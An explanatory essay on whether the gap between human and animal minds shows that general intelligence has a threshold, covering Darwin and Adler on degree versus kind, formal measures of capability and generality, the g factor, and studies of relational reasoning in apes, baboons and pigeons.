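# The gap between human and animal minds as a guide to whether general intelligence has a threshold

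## The question and the kinds of difference it turns on

Human beings learn and act across far more domains than any other animal. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether human minds have more of something that other animals' minds also have, or have something that those minds lack. More recently, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether machines must also cross a threshold before they become general, and they cite the human case as evidence.

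Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare human abilities with those of a falcon and a whale in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page from the online companion to their book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface. Humans fly faster and dive deeper in machines they designed. No human ancestor had to build a submarine, so the plans for one cannot be in our genes, and people must learn how to build one.

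The human brain, which does this learning, looks fairly ordinary for a primate. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, a review of research comparing people with other animals, Laland and Seed (2021) report that it has three times the volume of a chimpanzee's brain and three times as many neurons. They also list other differences, including a higher proportion of neocortex, more connections within the prefrontal cortex and a longer period of development. Still, a factor of three seems small beside the difference in what the two species achieve, given that chimpanzees have only about 20 types of tool.

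In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals "certainly one of degree and not of kind." He still thought the difference was large. He imagined an ape admitting that it could plan to plunder a garden and break nuts with stones, but that the thought of shaping a stone into a tool was beyond it. Darwin's evidence was that memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and even reason appear in other animals, usually in an early form and sometimes in a well-developed one. He also judged the mental gap between a scale insect and an ant to be greater than the gap between man and the highest mammal. Since the ant and the scale insect are both classed as insects, he saw no reason to give humans a kingdom of their own.

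Darwin also conceded that certain powers, such as self-consciousness and abstraction, might be peculiar to humans. If so, he wrote, they may be incidental results of other highly advanced faculties, which he traced mainly to the long use of language. That leaves room for a power that only humans have but that results from a difference in degree. A philosopher gave this possibility a proper name ninety-six years later.

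### The analogy with machines

A *narrow optimizer* is a program that searches for or learns good choices in one fixed domain. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers. A *pretrained model* is a neural network first trained on a large, broad body of data and then used or adapted for many tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, on a huge collection of text, and the same network can translate a paragraph, summarise it or answer questions about it.

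*Capability* is the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, so a program that beats grandmasters has more chess capability than one that beats beginners. *Generality* is how evenly a system succeeds across different kinds of problems up to a given difficulty. A ten-year-old who can read a map, retell a story and learn a new card game about equally well has a good deal of generality, but far less chess capability than Deep Blue.

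Generality comes in amounts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the program that conquered the board game Go, went on to break earlier records in chess and to excel at Atari video games. It still could not drive to the store and buy milk. Researchers have proposed formal measures of generality, but the informal sense is enough to state the analogy:

1. Humans are far more general than any other animal.
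2. This came about by a *threshold*: some gradually changing quantity reached a value at which behaviour changed abruptly. (The rival version: it came about by degrees.)
3. Machines gain generality in a relevantly similar way.
4. So the line between narrow optimizers and pretrained models is sharp. (The rival version: it is graded.)

Almost everyone accepts premise 1, though its defenders range from people who think humans are merely versatile to people who think human minds are universal, in the sense that one computer can run any program. Both versions of the argument depend mainly on premise 3. Someone who rejects it can't draw conclusions about machines from any view about apes.

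The conclusion also depends on assuming that narrow optimizers differ from pretrained models roughly as other animals differ from humans. This is doubtful, because a chimpanzee is far less specialized than Deep Blue. Laland and Seed call it untenable to view animal minds as bundles of special-purpose adaptations and only the human mind as general. Mice and rats that do well on one test of learning tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists interpret in people as general intelligence. If other mammals already have somewhat general minds, then any human threshold separated moderately general minds from very general ones. Any threshold between Deep Blue and GPT-3 could lie at a quite different level of generality.

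### Degree, superficial kind, radical kind

Premise 2 is framed as a choice between a threshold and a continuum. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), the American philosopher Mortimer Adler drew distinctions that show why this is often a bad way to frame the question. In the book's first chapter, *The Question About Man* (reissued in 2011), Adler complained that people, including scientists, constantly use the words "degree" and "kind" but seldom understand them. He asked how humans differ from everything else on earth, including machines, and allowed three basic answers.

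Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler's later restatement, *Intellect* (reissued in 2020), gives the example of two runways of different lengths. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. Something in between is always possible when the difference is one of degree, but not when it is a real difference in kind.

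Adler then divided differences in kind into two types. The philosopher Judith Economos, in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), quotes his definition of a *superficial difference in kind* as one "based on and explained by an underlying difference in degree", where one thing lies above a critical threshold and the other below it. The standard example is that people can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe steam, although all three are the same substance and differ only in the motion of their molecules. A *radical difference in kind* is not explained by any underlying difference in degree, even if some such difference is necessary for it.

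Adler believed that humans differ radically from other animals. He argued that only humans make statements, and that making statements requires concepts. Concepts are universal, in that the concept of a dog covers every dog, including those the speaker has never seen. But everything physical is a particular thing in a particular place. Adler concluded that concepts cannot be acts of a physical organ, and that human thought must therefore involve something immaterial.

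Economos had a good reply. Someone who says the word "dog" makes a particular noise, although the word is not itself any particular noise. A brain could similarly think of a universal by being in a particular state. She also thought the notion of a difference in kind was weaker than it looks, since by Adler's definition a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one.

Adler was not certain of the radical view. In *Intellect* he hesitated to give any other example of a radical difference in nature, because he expected someone to find an underlying difference in degree. He also named a test that could prove him wrong. In a 1967 lecture with the same title as the book, he accepted that if a machine could converse in typed text on any subject so well that a questioner could only guess which party was the machine, this would prove that humans differ only superficially in kind. Repeated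 failures would only make the radical view more probable. Pretrained language models now hold conversations of this sort, which on Adler's own terms rules out the radical view and leaves the other two.

A difference in degree and a difference in kind can be much closer than the terms suggest, because a gradual change can cross a threshold. Ice warms gradually, but it turns to water when it reaches its melting point. Human brains could likewise have grown in small steps over many generations, while the behaviour they supported became new in kind somewhere along the way. Adler himself considered this possibility, comparing the size and complexity of the brain to molecular motion. Someone who follows Darwin and someone who insists that only humans have grammar may therefore be describing the same history but measuring different things.

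Two people can agree on the quantity and the behaviour and still dispute whether the behaviour rises steadily or changes abruptly. It is also easy to claim that there is a threshold somewhere. In a 1966 lecture, *The continuity of nature*, Adler observed that materialist philosophers had reconciled visible differences in kind with a continuous nature by positing critical thresholds, and that only scientific evidence could establish that these thresholds exist. Physicists have established them for water, but there is no agreement yet on which quantity to measure behaviour against when studying minds.

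### How small differences grow into large ones

It helps to have some actual mechanisms in hand, because "threshold" covers several that behave quite differently.

The cleanest is a chain reaction. Suppose that each event triggers *k* more events on average. The events might be atoms splitting in a lump of uranium, or useful tricks, each of which leads people to others. One event leads to *k*, those lead to *k*², and so on, so the total is

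*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying the sum *S* by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − *kS* = 1, and therefore *S* = 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. Raising *k* from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the total from 10 to 100, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.59 increases the total only from 2 to about 2.4. At *k* = 1 the total grows without bound, and above 1 each round is larger than the last until something runs out.

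In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a runaway nuclear reaction needs no special "superneutrons", only slightly more of the same uranium, and they go on to use this as an argument about AI. A reaction that dies out and one that runs away are different sorts of event, but the difference in kind is superficial in exactly Adler's sense, because it depends on whether the neutron multiplication factor is below or above 1.

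Tasks with many steps give a second mechanism. Suppose one creature performs each step correctly 90% of the time and another 99% of the time, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that any failed step ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the first creature succeeds about 35% of the time and the second about 90%. On a hundred-step task, the first succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts and the second about 37% of the time. An observer who saw only finished products of the longer task would conclude that the second creature could do it and the first could not.

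Strictly speaking, there is no threshold here. The curve is smooth throughout, and because reliability cannot exceed 100%, there is no point after which performance grows without limit. Much of the apparent jump comes from counting only complete successes. If we count correct steps instead, the two creatures score 9 and 9.9 out of ten, which is a modest improvement.

A small change in method can have the same effect as a large gain in skill. Suppose the creature with 90% reliability learns to notice when a step has failed and to try that step once more. It now fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in a hundred. Its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on the ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. If something like this happened in human evolution, a researcher comparing humans and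 apes on single actions might find little difference.

Other abilities need several parts, each of which has to be good enough. A bicycle missing only its chain can't be pedaled, and adding the chain fixes that, but the chain alone doesn't explain how a bicycle works. If Anyone Builds It lists this as a possible explanation of the human case, with several factors that each had to mature before they could work together. If so, looking for a single cause would be misleading, because whichever part arrived last would look like the one that mattered.

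In a milder version, no part has to reach a minimum, and the factors multiply together. If each of five factors improves by 20%, their product grows to about 2.5 times its original size.

Laland and Seed favour an account of this type. They find no uniquely human trait that explains human performance by itself, and they attribute the difference to abilities that reinforce one another. Planning is one of their examples. Western scrub-jays, given the chance to store food overnight, put more of it in a room where they had learned to expect no breakfast, so some preparation for the future is not unique to humans. But a person can also describe a plan to someone else, hear an objection, and reflect that the forecast may be wrong, and each of these abilities makes the others more useful. The evidence for this account is mostly that single-cause accounts have kept failing, which is weaker evidence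 than measuring the interactions directly would be.

In the last case, nothing grows, but a gap can appear because the things that used to fill it have gone. Adler called this an *apparent* difference in kind, and in the 1966 lecture he illustrated it with a rainbow. If you black out some bands of the spectrum, the remaining colours look like separate kinds, but the continuum returns when you uncover the missing bands. He read Darwin's account of species in the same way. Varieties shade into one another until the intermediate ones die out, and the survivors then look distinct.

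The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf applies the point to minds in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008). Autapomorphies are traits that set a species apart from its nearest relatives. He argues that the real reason for the apparent discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds is that all the closely related hominids are extinct. A few tens of thousands of years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the earth with several of them. A review of Suddendorf's book *The Gap* (2013) in Scientific American's *MIND Reviews* mentions the tiny *Homo floresiensis*, who made stone tools on an Indonesian island, and Neanderthals, who used fire, wore clothes, cared for their sick and had brains at least as large as those of people today. Humans very likely contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. The publisher's summary on the book's *About the Book* page adds that the gap is still widening, less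 because humans are getting smarter than because they are killing off the apes.

Suddendorf is surely right that the extinctions explain why we meet no intermediate minds today. They explain less about the distance between humans and chimpanzees, which would be just as large if Neanderthals were still alive. Suddendorf also holds that many extinct hominins shared the two capacities he considers decisive, the ability to imagine scenarios and the drive to link minds together. That would put those hominins on the human side of the gap and place the crossing in some earlier, less well-documented ancestor. The extinctions do remove the best evidence on premise 2. Fossils show that brain size passed through intermediate values, but only tests on the extinct intermediate species could show directly whether ability rose smoothly with it.

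### Four places where a jump could be

Premise 2 is also ambiguous about what jumped. It could be at least four things: the mechanism inside the head, an individual's ability at a given kind of problem, the range of problems the individual can handle, or the effects on the world. Any of these can change abruptly while the others barely change.

As for mechanism, human and chimpanzee brains have many known differences, mostly in amount. Adler thought Broca's area was an exception because he took it to be a speech centre found in no other animal. Laland and Seed report that in humans it is also active in preparing movements, ordering actions, and recognising and imitating the actions of others. These other roles make it a poor candidate for a language organ that arrived all at once.

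Comparisons of individual ability in humans and other animals give mixed results, depending on the task. When a reward might drop out of either of two exits, human children from the age of three or four hold a hand under each, and apes in the same experiments did not, which suggests a sharp difference. But children asked to make a tool unaided by bending a piece of wire into a hook, a task that a crow has solved, do no better than other flexible tool-users until they are eight or nine.

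Premise 1 is about breadth, which can vary independently of ability. Deep Blue was a leap in ability with almost no breadth, while another system could handle a thousand kinds of problem, all of them badly. Laland and Seed describe people as "flexible cognitive all-rounders" but report little evidence so far that the human capacity for domain-general thinking is vastly superior to that of other animals. They leave open the possibility that tests have missed such a difference. If the finding stands, human breadth comes from many strong abilities working together, and anyone searching for one general faculty that switched on is looking for the wrong thing.

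The contrast between humans and other animals is most striking in their effects on the world, but these effects are the least informative about brains. Human numbers and range don't fit the pattern for other vertebrates, and no other animal has technology nearly as complex. Yet people with brains like today's lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city. Their brains can have changed very little in that time compared with what they went on to build. A chain reaction in shared knowledge would produce this history if its multiplication factor, *k*, gradually rose past 1, even if individuals were no cleverer than their grandparents. A moon landing is strong evidence that something in human affairs crossed a threshold, but showing that the brain crossed one requires separate evidence about what individuals can do when they have no one to learn from.

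## Measuring generality separately from capability

"More intelligent" can mean more capable or more general. Tests of individuals can settle where a jump occurred only if they measure the two separately. If our ancestors gained capability smoothly and generality suddenly, or the other way round, a single intelligence score would not show which one jumped.

Average scores can also hide differences in generality. In *I.G.*, a technical report on measuring generality, Hernández-Orallo (2018) imagines two agents (an agent is any person, animal or program that takes a test). One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75 on five tests, and the other scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but the first looks more general.

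In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) define a fully general agent as one that solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. They don't measure generality by how much an agent's scores vary between tests, because tests differ in difficulty and nearly everyone does worse on hard ones. A child who gets every addition problem right and every calculus problem wrong has very uneven scores, but this shows only that calculus is too hard for the child. The variation also depends on how the tester sorts problems into tests.

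### A curve of success against difficulty

To turn this into a number, give each problem a difficulty *h*, and let ψ(*h*) be the fraction of problems of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Capability, *C*, is the area under this curve:

*C* = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5, in the same units as difficulty.

The next quantity, *M*, weights each success by its difficulty:

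*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

For a given capability, *M* is smallest when the successes are packed as far as possible toward the easy end. The agent then solves everything up to difficulty *C* and nothing above it, and *M* is *C*²/2. Trading a success on an easy problem for one on a harder problem raises *M*. So 2*M* − *C*² is zero for the perfectly general agent and positive for everyone else. Its square root is the *spread*, and generality is the reciprocal of that:

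spread = √(2*M* − *C*²)

generality = 1/spread

Three hypothetical agents attempt problems with difficulties from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Agent B solves half the problems at every difficulty. Agent C, unusually, solves every problem above difficulty 5 and none below it.

| Agent | Capability | *M* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
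| B | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

B is the specialist. If half the problems are arithmetic and half are vocabulary, a program that solves all the arithmetic and none of the vocabulary has B's curve. So does someone who flips a coin on every problem. To avoid mistaking unreliability for specialization, Hernández-Orallo, in a 2018 report, counts a problem as solved only if the agent would succeed on it often enough, say 70% of the time, so the coin-flipper solves none of the problems.

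Raw generality is misleading when agents differ in capability. Suppose one problem in a hundred is a chess problem, and Deep Blue solves all of those and nothing else. Its capability on the whole set is 0.1 and its spread is about 1, so its generality is about 1, five times B's. Its spread is small only because it solves so few problems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore rescale generality. Their *normalised generality* is +1 for an agent like A, 0 for any agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, such as Deep Blue or B, and −1 for an agent like C.

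The result also depends on which problems are in the set. On a set of only chess problems, Deep Blue might look very general. In two computer chess championships, with the opponent's strength as the measure of difficulty, the programs' average generality scores were 0.41 and 0.73. The 496 people who took a maze test averaged 0.31. The programs scored higher because they are more consistent within chess, not because they are more general than people.

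### Scores of people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 programs at continuing series of letters. They measured the difficulty of each series by the length of the shortest program that generates it, adjusted for running time, so the scale did not depend on how the people or programs performed. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but failed easy series that followed other patterns. Among the people, the more capable tended to be more general.

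Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also reanalysed an object-recognition experiment in which people, five rhesus macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures matched it. People had the highest capability and the highest generality, and one of the networks came second on both. Yet on the least distorted pictures the people and the monkeys always scored above 60%, and none of the networks did. Users of today's language models will be familiar with such failures on easy tasks. Capability and generality were strongly correlated across the eight groups (0.92), but the range of difficulties was narrow, and they warn that this alone might have produced the correlation.

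On another benchmark, though, simple programs that learn by trial and error were about as capable as people and more general.

The results for animals are harder to interpret. Ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already met, with up to 72 odours to remember. Most of the rats' performance changed little as the number of odours grew, whereas a rat with a fixed memory capacity would do well up to some number and then fail. The rats' average normalised generality was 0.28. These results could mean that the rats were good with some odours and bad with others, or that the number of odours has little to do with how hard a trial is for a rat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat a group's average as a sign of how well the difficulty scale explains its behaviour, so a low score may mean that the scale is a poor one.

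### How much depends on the difficulty scale

Measured capability depends a lot on the difficulty scale, even when the agents' behaviour stays the same. Of the three agents above, A and B have equal capability only because difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10. Replacing each difficulty *h* with *h*²/10 keeps the problems in the same order and over the same range but squeezes the easy ones together. A's capability then falls to 2.5, while B's stays at 5. Replacing *h* with √(10*h*) instead stretches the easy end and raises A's capability to about 7.1, while B's is still 5.

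Stretching the difficulty scale does not affect A's generality, since an agent that solves everything up to some point still does so, but changing the order of the problems can. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ran 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. They measured a flower's difficulty by how many of its ten nearest neighbours belonged to a different species, and separately by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify it. Both measures are reasonable, but the most capable program was a neural network on one scale and a linear discriminant on the other, and the most general program also changed. More capable programs tended to be less general on the neighbour scale, but not on the question scale.

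The worst way to measure difficulty when comparing species would be by how many people fail a task. People would then look general almost by definition, because the problems most of them solve would count as easy. A chimpanzee that found different things easy would appear to have strange gaps in its abilities. Scales based on the problem itself, such as program length or the number of items to remember, avoid this, but nobody has one that covers cracking nuts, following a pointing finger and planning a hunt.

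### The g factor

Most psychologists who write about general intelligence mean *g*, a single statistical factor that summarises the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Charles Spearman noticed in the early twentieth century that people who do well on one such test usually do well on others. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers now extract similar factors from the scores of language models.

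*g* describes how scores vary within a population. An individual's score on *g* measures how much ability they have, not how evenly it is spread. Two people with the same score can have very different profiles, like the two agents who averaged 0.8. *g* also depends on what is in the sample. Adding a thousand copies of a strange program would change *g* for everybody, but each individual's curve over difficulty would stay the same, provided the difficulties don't come from the sample's own results.

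Still, the two ideas are related. If everyone in a population were perfectly general, anyone more capable than you would solve every problem you solve, and scores on different tests would rise and fall together. But scores can also rise and fall together when people are not perfectly general. Burkart and colleagues mention a model in which mental processes start independent in infancy and strengthen one another as a child develops, which makes test scores correlate without any general faculty in the brain.

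The evidence for *g* in animals is best in rodents. Laland and Seed report that several studies of rhesus monkeys, tamarins and chimpanzees fit a general factor and others don't, probably because most of the samples are too small. Another factor, *G*, describes differences between species instead of individuals, and it correlates with brain size. Primate species that do well on one kind of laboratory test tend to do well on others, and species that often use tools in the wild also tend to innovate, learn from one another, deceive one another and eat a varied diet.

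Burkart and colleagues ask why natural selection would favour general learning, which is slow, error-prone and needs a lot of brain tissue that uses much energy. A specialised mechanism solves a recurring problem quickly and efficiently. A digger wasp, for example, measures its burrow with a fixed routine, which it has to restart from the beginning if interrupted. They propose that general learning is favoured because young animals that can learn from others acquire useful skills more efficiently. They conclude that both humans and other vertebrates have a mixture of inborn mechanisms and skills that they learned with general abilities and then practised until they became automatic. Laland and Seed similarly reject the idea that animals have only special-purpose minds and humans have general ones.

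Other researchers doubt that *g* can support these conclusions. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of any mind, so it can't tell us how minds evolved. Buskell (2017), in *Domains of generality*, objects that Burkart and colleagues use the term for several non-equivalent things. These are fair criticisms. A correlation between tests could come from one shared process, from many processes that develop together, or from differences in health or eyesight.

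The most direct comparison of humans with apes did not find that a single factor explained performance in either. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees*, published in Psychological Science, reports how 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children did on 15 tasks. Both species had a factor for spatial ability. The chimpanzees had one other factor, and the children had two. If anything, the children's abilities were more divided than the chimpanzees', which one would not expect if a general faculty had suddenly appeared in humans. But two-year-olds have most of their development ahead of them, and a different set of tasks might give different factors.

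High capability does not seem to reduce generality, although one finding about *g* suggested that it might. Spearman found that test scores correlated more weakly among people of normal ability (0.47) than among people of low ability (0.78). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for the same effect with their own measure in thirteen sets of results and found it clearly in only one, the irises on the neighbour scale.

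### Definitions based on learning

So far, researchers have used the difficulty curve to measure what an agent can already do. People have to learn how to build a submarine, so a measure of learning might capture the human advantage better.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent π placed in an environment μ, which sends it observations and rewards in response to its actions. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, added up with weights:

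Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has to find out by acting, so agents that learn quickly collect more reward.

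Some weighting is unavoidable. If every logically possible pattern of experience were equally likely, we could learn nothing about the future from the past, and all learning methods would do equally well on average. Mathematicians call these results "no free lunch" theorems. Legg and Hutter's weighting amounts to assuming that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones.

Their weights cause several problems. Hernández-Orallo objects that a few very simple environments get most of the total weight. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and because that length is in the exponent, a difference of 10 bits between two languages changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. An environment with a short description can also be hard, like Go, whose rules fit on a page. *K* is impossible to compute in general, so the definition works better as an ideal than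 as a test. Its main drawback for the present question is that it adds all the results into one number, so an agent with a perfect record in a handful of simple environments can tie with one that does moderately well in thousands of others.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce skill with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. Suppose two players reach the same strength at chess from the same starting knowledge, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They have the same capability, but by Chollet's definition the first player is far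 more intelligent.

To test this, Chollet created ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object that tests of this type don't predict how well language models answer questions, summarise text or write code, and they argue for evaluating generality instead of intelligence. Their objection matters to anyone choosing a model to use, but it is less of a problem for Chollet, since a model can summarise well because it has seen millions of summaries.

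Measuring how efficiently apes learn new skills could tell us more about them than measuring the skills they already have, but a fair comparison with children is hard to arrange. A child comes to an experiment with years of language and teaching, which the experimenter has to correct for under Chollet's definition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest extending their curve to learning by making difficulty depend on how much help the learner gets and which other skills it already has, but they leave this to future research.

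### Whether chimpanzees are already general

Some people who write about AI hold that humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general, just as someone with a doctorate is more capable than a child but not more general. Any mammal perceives a changing world, predicts what will happen next, moves accordingly and learns from its mistakes. A mouse's brain is smaller than a human's but has much the same layout. They argue that anyone who could build an artificial mouse would have done most of the work of building an artificial human.

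The difficulty curve shows that this position is at least coherent. If chimpanzees solved everything up to difficulty 3 and humans everything up to 8, both would be perfectly general, and they would differ only in capability.

There is a little evidence for it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to results from a battery of physical and social tests given to humans, chimpanzees and orangutans, and found an average normalised generality of 0.91. That is very high, though the method inflates it somewhat. They had no independent scale of difficulty, so they turned each test into a series of rising pass marks. Anyone who reaches a high mark has also reached all the lower ones, so no score can fall below zero.

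On the other side, *General intelligence*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, points to the variety of things humans learn. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. A person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. The entry concedes that no mind can solve everything, but calls it a fallacy to conclude from this that problem-solving is only a continuum and the human range is unremarkable.

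The two sides mostly agree about what chimpanzees can do, but they measure generality differently. Suppose there are ten fields, and the easiest problem in the first has difficulty 1, in the second 2, and so on up to 10. A chimpanzee at level 3 can work in three fields and a human at level 8 in eight. Someone who counts fields will say that humans are far more general, while someone who looks at the curves will say that both species solve every problem up to their level. So the premise that humans are far more general than other animals is partly a claim about capability.

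Showing that chimpanzees are less general in the stricter sense would require finding easy problems that they fail. Pointing may be one. Laland and Seed report that human infants point to inform others from the age of twelve months, while other apes do not point to help others and don't seem to understand when humans do. If following a pointing finger is easy, then an animal that can use five tools in a row to get food has a real gap in its abilities. But it may seem easy to us only because we do it in infancy, and we can't tell without a difficulty scale that covers both tool use and pointing. For now, the claim that chimpanzees are already about as general as we are is plausible for physical problems and doubtful for social ones.

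Counting fields also shows how a jump in breadth could come from a smooth rise in capability. In the example, species gain fields one at a time because the entry points are evenly spaced. Suppose instead that reading, law, algebra and engineering all become possible at about difficulty 6. A species that moves from 5.9 to 6.1 can then learn four new subjects, even though its capability has barely risen and its curve has kept the same shape.

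## Reasoning about relations as the proposed dividing line

If reading, law, algebra and engineering all become possible at about the same point, they may depend on a single ability. One candidate is systematic reasoning about relations between relations. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that many animals respond to relations between things, but only humans reason in this way. In their view, this difference shows up in nearly everything people do, from reading maps to working out what somebody else believes. Their paper is probably the strongest modern case against Darwin's claim that human and animal minds differ only in degree.

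*Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees*, a study of whether insects can notice relations, opens with a mistake that preschool children make. When asked "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?", they often answer "duckling", picking something that looks like what was in the question. Older children answer "cub" because they notice that a duckling is a duck's young and look for what has the same relation to a tiger.

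Perceptual relations are ones an animal can see or hear, such as one thing being larger than another, or nearer, or the same colour. A higher-order relation holds between other relations. Being someone's grandmother, for example, means being the mother of their mother or father. A monkey can learn which infants spend their time with which females, but Penn and colleagues find no evidence that any animal understands how being a grandmother relates to being a mother.

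### Physical symbol systems

They measure minds against the *physical symbol system*, an idea from the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Such a system stores separate symbols, combines them into structures, and applies rules to those structures regardless of what the symbols stand for.

To represent the thought that John loves Mary, the system combines symbols for John, Mary and loving, and records that John is the lover and Mary the beloved. It can swap the roles to represent a different thought, that Mary loves John, with the same symbols. It can also follow rules that hold whoever fills the roles. For example, if *R* is a relation such as "taller than" or "older than", it can conclude *R*(*a*, *c*) from *R*(*a*, *b*) and *R*(*b*, *c*), even if it has never come across *a*, *b* or *c* before.

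Penn and colleagues think that people approximate a physical symbol system fairly well, though human brains aren't literally such systems. Animals, they say, approximate some of its features much less well and others not at all. They accept that scrub-jays remember what they hid, where and when, for huge numbers of hiding places, and that an animal that can represent A as dominating B can probably also represent B as dominating A. But on this account, animals lack the idea of a role as separate from whoever fills it. People use such ideas constantly, for example when they group tools by something other than how they look.

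It is not obvious whether this is a difference in degree or in kind. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, a commentary published with the article, Wasserman (2008) pointed out that Penn and colleagues argue for a difference in kind but then describe it as a difference in how closely minds approximate a symbol system. Penn and colleagues replied that they meant a gap between living species, which is compatible with a continuum that extinct species once filled. They also rejected Adler's categories. They consider the difference more than superficial, since human brains differ from others in more than one quantity, but less than radical, since explaining it requires nothing immaterial. That seems right, because a new way of connecting brain cells doesn't fit either category very well.

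Penn and colleagues suggest what the new connections might do. Holyoak and the psychologist John Hummel had built a computer model called LISA, in which the unit for a role is active at the same time as the unit for whatever fills it. "John" can be active with "lover" at one moment and with "beloved" at another, so the model can combine the same parts in new ways while keeping them distinct. Because this was hard to achieve in a neural network, Penn and colleagues infer that the human ability is unlikely to have been a by-product of a bigger brain, and that our ancestors needed a demanding change in how the brain was organised.

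If they are right, the mechanism itself changed abruptly, rather than some quantity growing gradually until it crossed a threshold. But the inference from LISA is weak. Researchers found something hard to build into the networks of 2008, long before anyone gave analogy problems to large language models, but that doesn't tell us how hard it was to evolve.

### The matching task

Most of the dispute about animals has centred on one test, *relational matching-to-sample*. In each trial the animal sees a pair of shapes, the sample, and then chooses between two other pairs. Suppose the sample is AA, say two circles, and the choices are BB, two crosses, and CD, a triangle and a square. BB is correct because its two shapes are the same as each other, as they are in the sample. If the sample is instead two different shapes, EF, the animal should choose GH over JJ. Neither choice contains a shape from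 the sample, so the animal can't succeed by looking for a familiar shape.

Many researchers considered success at this task a simple form of analogy, and several species succeed. Chimpanzees pass with pairs of items, and pigeons pass when each display contains 16 items.

Penn and colleagues object that an animal can pass without thinking about relations at all. It can estimate how varied the sample looks and then choose the display that looks about as varied. One measure of variety is Shannon's entropy:

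*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the proportion of the display made up by each kind of item. The pair AA contains only one kind of item, so its entropy is 0. In the pair AB, each item makes up half the display, so the entropy is 1 bit. Sixteen different items have an entropy of 4 bits, and sixteen identical ones have 0. An animal that followed the rule "if the sample has low variety, pick the display with low variety" would choose correctly every time. It would need to remember only roughly how varied the sample was, not the shapes or how they were related.

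There was evidence that baboons did something like this. In *Discriminating the relation between relations* (2001), Fagot, Wasserman and Young taught two baboons to match displays of 16 pictures, then cut the sample display to two pictures. The baboons still did well when the two pictures were the same but fell to chance when they were different. The same change hardly affected people. The baboons' results would be expected if they were judging variety, measured as entropy. A "same" sample has an entropy of 0 however many pictures it contains, but cutting a "different" sample from 16 pictures to two lowers its entropy from 4 bits to 1, which is harder to tell from 0.

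In another experiment that Penn and colleagues cite, baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or neither was. They needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80% right with new pairs. If the baboons had had a general concept of sameness, they would probably have needed far fewer.

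That left Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as symbols. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could complete analogies, including one in which a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Later tests with geometric figures showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, because each involved two changes. Nobody has repeated the padlock and tin can result with Sarah or any other animal.

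### Testing the variability explanation

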